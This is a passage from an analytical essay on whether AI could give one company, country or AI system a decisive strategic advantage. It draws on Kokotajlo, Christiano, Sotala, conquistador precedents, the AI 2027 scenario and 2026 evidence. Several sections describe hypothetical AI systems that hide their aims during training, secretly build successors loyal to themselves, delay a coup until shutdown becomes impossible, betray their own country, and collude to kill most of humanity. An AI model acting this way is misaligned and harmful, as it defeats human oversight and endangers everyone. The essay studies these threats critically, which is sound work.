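The retraction does not apply equally to countries and companies. Christiano had told Kokotajlo that a major world power might well pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. But he objected to the idea that a much smaller group could do it.

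Kokotajlo still thought a company might manage it if progress were uneven. He guessed that having 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. The illustration above does not support this guess. If the leader makes 30% of its new ideas itself and the rest are public, it has 1,200 private ideas after three years and needs nine years to reach 3,000. The guess could still be right if private discoveries greatly sped up the leader's research, or if other companies stopped publishing too.

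Readers of the review questioned the model itself. One asked whether the power to dominate should depend on the number of ideas rather than on time. Kokotajlo called his model "a bit janky" and said he would like to see data on whether the lead needed for domination has shortened as the world has produced more ideas per year. Another reader noted that ideas in any one field become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Projects might then advance in bursts in different fields, and one might gain an overwhelming advantage in a single important ability without leading overall, in which case a simple count of ideas would be a poor measure of power.

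A third doubt favored the leader. If technology speeds up far more than spying and leaking do, hoarding it becomes easier than in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed and thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the shrinking time lead.

He also questioned the assumption that a company would have to defeat a country. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, backed by advanced technology and some dirty tricks, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company. The company would then need a lead in persuasion and political skill, and it could use the power of the state it captured.

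### Cortés and Pizarro

Kokotajlo's evidence that a small group can take control of a much larger one came from the European conquests of the early sixteenth century. In a 2014 discussion hosted by KatjaGrace, the reader JoshuaFox had already proposed Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examined them at more length. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and by 1521 he had conquered an Aztec empire of several million people. Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

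The invaders had better weapons than their opponents, but Kokotajlo did not think the weapons were good enough to explain the victories. He gave equal weight to strategy and diplomacy, which the conquistadors had practiced in earlier conquests and first encounters. He inferred that an AI would not need miraculous technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over.

The main objection came from Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong writer, who argued that smallpox and other infections had wrecked the American empires, so their fall is little evidence of what a modest technological advantage can do. Kokotajlo replied that even if nine-tenths of the population had died, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett thought a society with such losses would no longer have a working chain of command. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might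 apply only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew this after reading three history books.

Disease mattered more in some of the three cases than in others. Cortés had entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and taken the emperor hostage before smallpox spread, whereas Pizarro found the Incas already suffering from an epidemic and a civil war. Plague played no part in Afonso's success, though Barnett objected that he mostly took trading ports. *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a Macmillan history textbook, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán in 1521 as much to smallpox as to military resources and strategy. According to another Macmillan textbook, historians point to a combination of factors, including the conquistadors' boldness and military superiority.

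Local allies mattered at least as much. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo therefore described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. An AI might do the same by advising one human faction in a war and ending up in charge of it. Readers of the talk added that the peoples of Mexico were rivals who wanted outside help against the strongest local power. They also noted that the Spaniards at first ruled through local elites and took a very long time to establish direct control.

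These conquests are good evidence against the idea that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else put together. When Cortés landed, nobody could have told from his men and weapons that he could take an empire, because he had yet to recruit most of his army. The conquests are weaker evidence about a company with a few months' lead in AI. The Aztecs had never dealt with Spaniards, while the company's rivals would understand its technology and have nearly equal systems. The successes are also better known than the failures. Kokotajlo estimated that half a dozen to a dozen other parties had wandered through the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes.

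### Losing control without a winner

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who worked with the Foundational Research Institute, thought that complete domination was too high a threshold for judging the danger. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause a global catastrophe. He defined such a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI that destroyed both civilization and itself would pass this threshold without ever dominating the world.

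Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argued that an AI could gain such an advantage without being superintelligent. He thought the crucial abilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, might emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. How much ability is dangerous depends on the world's defenses. A person who commands a nuclear arsenal can already cause a catastrophe with ordinary human intelligence.

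Sotala also explained why an AI might attack before it could expect to win. Imagine two AI systems that could each take over the world if they had enough time to prepare. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. A system whose chance of success is 10% today and will be 5% next month does better to act today. An AI that has fallen behind may therefore be more dangerous than one with a comfortable lead. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several weak systems make such desperate attempts and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

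Kokotajlo came to think that the date of an AI takeover mattered less than the date after which nobody could prevent it, which *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* called the point of no return. It might come while a dangerous AI was still confined, if other developers were about to build their own and there was no time to persuade them to stop. It might also come when AI was making so much money that political opposition blocked any attempt to slow it down, or when AI used for persuasion had made politics so tribal that governments could no longer take the risk seriously. None of these scenarios requires anyone to have a decisive strategic advantage at the time. However, points of no return are hard to use for prediction because people might not recognize one when they passed it. Kokotajlo acknowledged that people might instead lose influence over the future gradually,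 over several years, and that this might already have begun.

Christiano (2019) had described such a loss of control in *What failure looks like*. He did not expect the usual scenario, a sudden takeover by one AI, unless the takeoff was very fast. In the slower version, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and these goals increasingly diverge from what people want. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police lower crime figures by suppressing complaints. Countries that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily.

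The other half of Christiano's account involves AI systems that seek influence. Such systems have a reason to perform well in training and to appear helpful, so developers might select for them unknowingly. Christiano did not know how common they would be, but found it very plausible that they would appear by default. They would cooperate with people until society depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed together. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might set off a chain of failures, after which the systems would have more to gain by seizing influence than by cooperating. The loss of control might also happen quietly, and military leaders might find one day that their automated forces ignored an order.

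In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo said that some version of this was now the most plausible disaster he could imagine, and he compared it to a coup by many AI systems acting together. It would not matter which company had been ahead. But the systems would have to act together, or at least fail together, and Christiano's account includes no estimate of how likely that is.

Even if people saw the danger, they might be unable to reverse course. In a December interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people had handed over their work. People would have no other way to get the work done, he said, and the systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to take it back.

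## AI 2027 and the dispute since 2025

Kokotajlo returned to the subject in April 2025 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how superintelligence might arrive and who would end up controlling it. He had worked at OpenAI in the meantime. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, and the team recommends neither as a plan.

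### Two companies and a theft

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain, and its American competitors are three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. US export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government responds by merging the country's best researchers into one group led by DeepCent and sending over 80% of its new chips to a single site beside a nuclear power plant.

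OpenBrain uses its AI mainly for AI research, so each system helps build the next. The table gives the pace of its research on algorithms as a multiple of the pace its staff could reach without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Pace of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
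| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

These gains are much smaller than one would expect from the number of AI workers. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments still need compute and each extra coder adds less than the one before. Better algorithms also account for only about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which AI does not speed up. If algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is therefore only about five times as fast.

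In the scenario, Chinese spies narrow OpenBrain's lead in February 2027 by stealing the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. They use an insider's login to reach about 25 servers and copy roughly 4% of the file from each, finishing in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has about half as much compute.

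By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AI speeds up research tenfold, as OpenBrain's did in June. A year earlier OpenBrain led by six months, but at 1.5 times the normal pace that lead was worth only nine months of ordinary algorithmic research. At 10 to 25 times the normal pace, a two-month lead is worth 20 to 50 months. By this rough calculation, which is not the authors' own, DeepCent has fallen further behind in research even though it has cut the time lead by two-thirds.

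Kokotajlo's 2021 correction, that public research tends to shrink a time lead as everyone speeds up, applies less strongly here. Both companies keep their research secret and rely on their own AI systems, and American security officials catch the last Chinese spy inside OpenBrain that August.

### From software to weapons

In AI 2027, the first military use of AI is hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond. By August 2027, American officials are asking whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenseless.

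After that, military power depends on factories. In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones where AI systems direct human workers in every detail of construction, and converted car factories begin to make robots. By the end of the year in *AI 2027*'s race ending, the zones produce a million robots a month. The new weapons include missile interceptors and a few thousand undersea drones that could follow an enemy's nuclear submarines and attack them all at once. A country that could do this might not have to fear nuclear retaliation, the main reason no one can conquer a nuclear power today.

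The argument that a lead of months could bring world domination is weakest at the step from research to weapons. Twenty to fifty months of research on algorithms is not equivalent to the same amount of weapons development, and building an arsenal takes longer than the lead lasts. China also has its own factories and AI to run them. The United States does not defeat China in a war in either ending of AI 2027.

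### Who holds power at the end

The two endings diverge in October 2027. Researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a whistleblower has told the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial, and the main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

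In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 and not the company. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because the United States is winning. Officials come to depend on Agent-5 for advice, and both countries let AI run their military buildup. In 2029 they agree to replace their AI systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both nations but serves the two AI systems that designed it. Those two systems would rather share power than fight. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

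In this version, the American lead over China never becomes decisive. The AI systems together gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, much as Christiano had feared, but they do not use it immediately. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in late 2027, but it waits because people might still manage to shut it down. Sotala had argued that an AI in danger of being overtaken has a reason to strike early, but Consensus-1 has no rival, and each month of waiting makes its success more certain.

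In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, down from 70 times with Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up by December. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies. OpenBrain regains its lead by buying most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 its AI makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's.

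DeepCent's next AI does not share China's goals, and it secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space. OpenBrain's AI accepts and tells the White House. In 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AI systems on both sides have planned for years. Other countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is controlled by the United States.

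This outcome is also a singleton, controlled by the committee of ten to twenty people, including the President. Some members have considered seizing power for themselves. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, which is the reason Bostrom gave in 2014. Members can also read each other's conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot in secret. The committee shows no such restraint abroad. When the AI presents options that include a compromise with China, the President chooses to try to win outright.

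AI 2027 concludes that an international race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. It argues that the leading country will by default build up a decisive technological and military advantage, and that the others will see this coming. The conclusion depends on the lead becoming decisive. If it never does, the countries might go on competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for forty years.

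### The dates

The authors chose 2027 because each of them thought it one of the most likely years for AI to automate coding, but their median estimates were later; Lifland's was 2030. In July 2025 they changed their forecasting model, which pushed its median back by a year and a half. They thought the final stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, could plausibly go five times faster or slower than in the story.

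These changes affect the race less than one might expect. A delay gives China more time to make its own chips, but Somala and Bye (2026) judged in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is unlikely to catch up with the American company Nvidia by 2030. A slower final stage would matter more, because if research never went more than five times as fast as normal, a two-month lead would equal at most ten months of research at the normal pace.

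### Would a lead of months be enough?

Alexander defended the story's geopolitics in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a 2025 post on his blog, by comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. If America were about to get nuclear weapons a year before Russia, it could win any conflict during that year. Russia would therefore have a reason to surrender or to gamble on destroying the American program, and America would have a reason to use its advantage before it disappeared. Alexander thought superintelligence would be decisive in the same sense, and might be more tempting to use because it could replace a government without bloodshed. A three-month lead could then be enough to cause a crisis.

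The comparison explains why a short lead could be dangerous, but it assumes that superintelligence is like the bomb. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and did not lead to conquest. A nuclear weapon also works or fails on a particular day, whereas AI improves gradually. The country in second place would have a system nearly as good as the leader's.

The value of being "nearly as good" depends on how growth behaves. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential, as in Bostrom's example of an accelerating takeoff. He added that the worst case is a sudden leap, after which the first project to make it might find all the other improvements before anyone else and take over. *AI 2027* describes accelerating growth without such a leap.

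Peter McCluskey, a blogger who writes about AI and investing, questioned whether a lead as small as the one in AI 2027 would be enough, and why only two projects are close to the front. AI 2027 does include other American companies. In July 2027 they release systems nearly as capable as OpenBrain's from January, which puts them about six months behind, and they lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down. The lobbying fails because OpenBrain has the President's support. In the slowdown ending, the government then closes the other companies' projects.

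So in the story, one American company is dominant partly because the government decides that it should be. That is possible, but it is a political prediction that does not follow from anything about AI. If three American companies were a month apart, the government would have to pick a winner or force a merger, and any of the three could sell to allies or lose staff to the others. The United States might still be ahead of China, but no single company would have a decisive strategic advantage.

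The way wars usually go is also a reason for doubt. Most are limited, with governments fighting over a border or a change of policy and stopping when their losses get too high. The side with better technology often fails to get what it wants, as the United States did in Afghanistan. The best reply is that in the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", China's government falls because its own AI has betrayed it, not because it loses an ordinary war. But this result depends on China trusting a system that the Americans have warned it about, and a more suspicious government might have survived.

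### Defense and sabotage

In July 2025, Buterin wrote a response to the scenario, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* so that he could add comments. Buterin's main objection was that the leading AI in the story gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's ability to protect themselves hardly changes. He argued that a world that can cure most diseases and cover the land with factories in a few years should also be able to filter its indoor air, detect new germs early and fix the flaws in its software. The biological attack of 2030 would then be much less certain to succeed. People could also use their own AI systems to guard against manipulation.

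In the race ending, Consensus-1 runs the factories, the armed forces and much of the government in both countries by 2030, so it would also control Buterin's air filters. This suggests that his defenses would work only if somebody installed them early and kept them under separate control. His objection is therefore strongest against a sudden attack by one project on a world that still has independent AI systems, and weaker once everyone has handed control to the same system.

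Rivals might also act before the leader is strong enough to dominate them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival nearing a monopoly on superintelligence. It would start with covert means such as cyberattacks and bomb data centers if necessary. Because every major power can do this, they argued, a bid for domination would fail. They compared the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

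In *AI 2027* both sides try sabotage, with modest results. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25% in late 2027 and 40% a few months later. China considers invading Taiwan, where a single company makes most of America's AI chips, and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centers, but neither country goes through with it. Whether deterrence would work depends on two conditions that neither work can settle. The trailing country has to recognize the danger in time, which is hard when the important progress takes place in secret over a few months, and it must be willing to risk war with a nuclear power over something that has not happened yet.

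A different argument is that racing for the advantage defeats its own purpose. A country races because it wants to control superintelligence before its rival does. If nobody can control the system, coming first gains the country nothing, and racing makes that failure more likely because it leaves no time for tests. In AI 2027's race ending, the committee decides not to stop because of the two-month lead.

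The argument supports a deal in which both countries stop. It does not show that one country should stop alone, because the result is just as bad if its rival carries on and builds an uncontrollable system. The difficulty with a deal is checking that the other side has kept its word. In the story, the technical means of checking exist by the end of 2027, but neither government trusts them. The argument also depends on how likely loss of control is. A government that put the risk at 5% and believed that its rival would otherwise rule the world might decide to race anyway.

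### The evidence from 2026

Several findings from 2026 bear on the story's assumptions about the companies and their computers, though none of them measures military power.

Progress has sped up about as much as *AI 2027* predicted. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

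In *AI 2027*, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic research by about the end of 2026. Since algorithms account for half of normal progress, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. METR's main estimate is higher than this and its figure for all companies is slightly lower, but the baselines differ, so the comparison is loose. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But at twice the old pace, a six-month lead equals only a year of progress at the earlier rate. In the story, a lead of months amounts to years of progress only when research goes 10 or 25 times as fast, and nobody has observed anything close to that.

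Companies are also keeping more to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. This is the sort of hoarding that Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 and Christiano thought unprofitable.

The strongest models are also staying inside the companies, at least for now. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Faisal (2026), summarizing the report for the news site Paktechstan, wrote that these sources described internal systems far more capable than anything on sale. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, offer narrower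 products to a few outsiders, or stop training stronger ones.

This fits the story, in which OpenBrain similarly withholds Agent-2 from the public, but it also fits the critics' case. Two American companies have such models, not one, as McCluskey's criticism would lead one to expect. The companies withhold them because the models are hard to contain, in some cases even during internal tests. A company that cannot control its best system does not have a decisive strategic advantage, however far ahead the system is.

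China is at least as far behind on compute as AI 2027 imagined. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers. Their estimate is the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much capacity, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI, the research group that published both studies, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

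A single data center can't represent a whole country, and China has sources of chips besides Huawei. Still, the evidence supports the idea that the United States could outpace China once AI does the research and compute limits progress. Access to chips doesn't give any one American company an advantage over the others, since they can all buy from Nvidia.

Diffusion is evidence for the opposite view. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported in July that China had spent the year closing the gap in AI and was betting on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. If Chinese companies can stay close with so much less compute, then compute is not yet the limit it becomes in the story, perhaps because they can still learn from what the leaders publish and sell. However, open models spread abilities that are already public and do not give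 a rival the systems that American companies keep to themselves. Public comparisons may also understate how far ahead those companies are.

The United States and China have also taken a small step toward a deal. Their heads of state agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats rebuff China's approaches until the United States is too far ahead to see a reason to stop. The real agreement came earlier, while neither side can be sure of winning, but it does not limit what either country may build.
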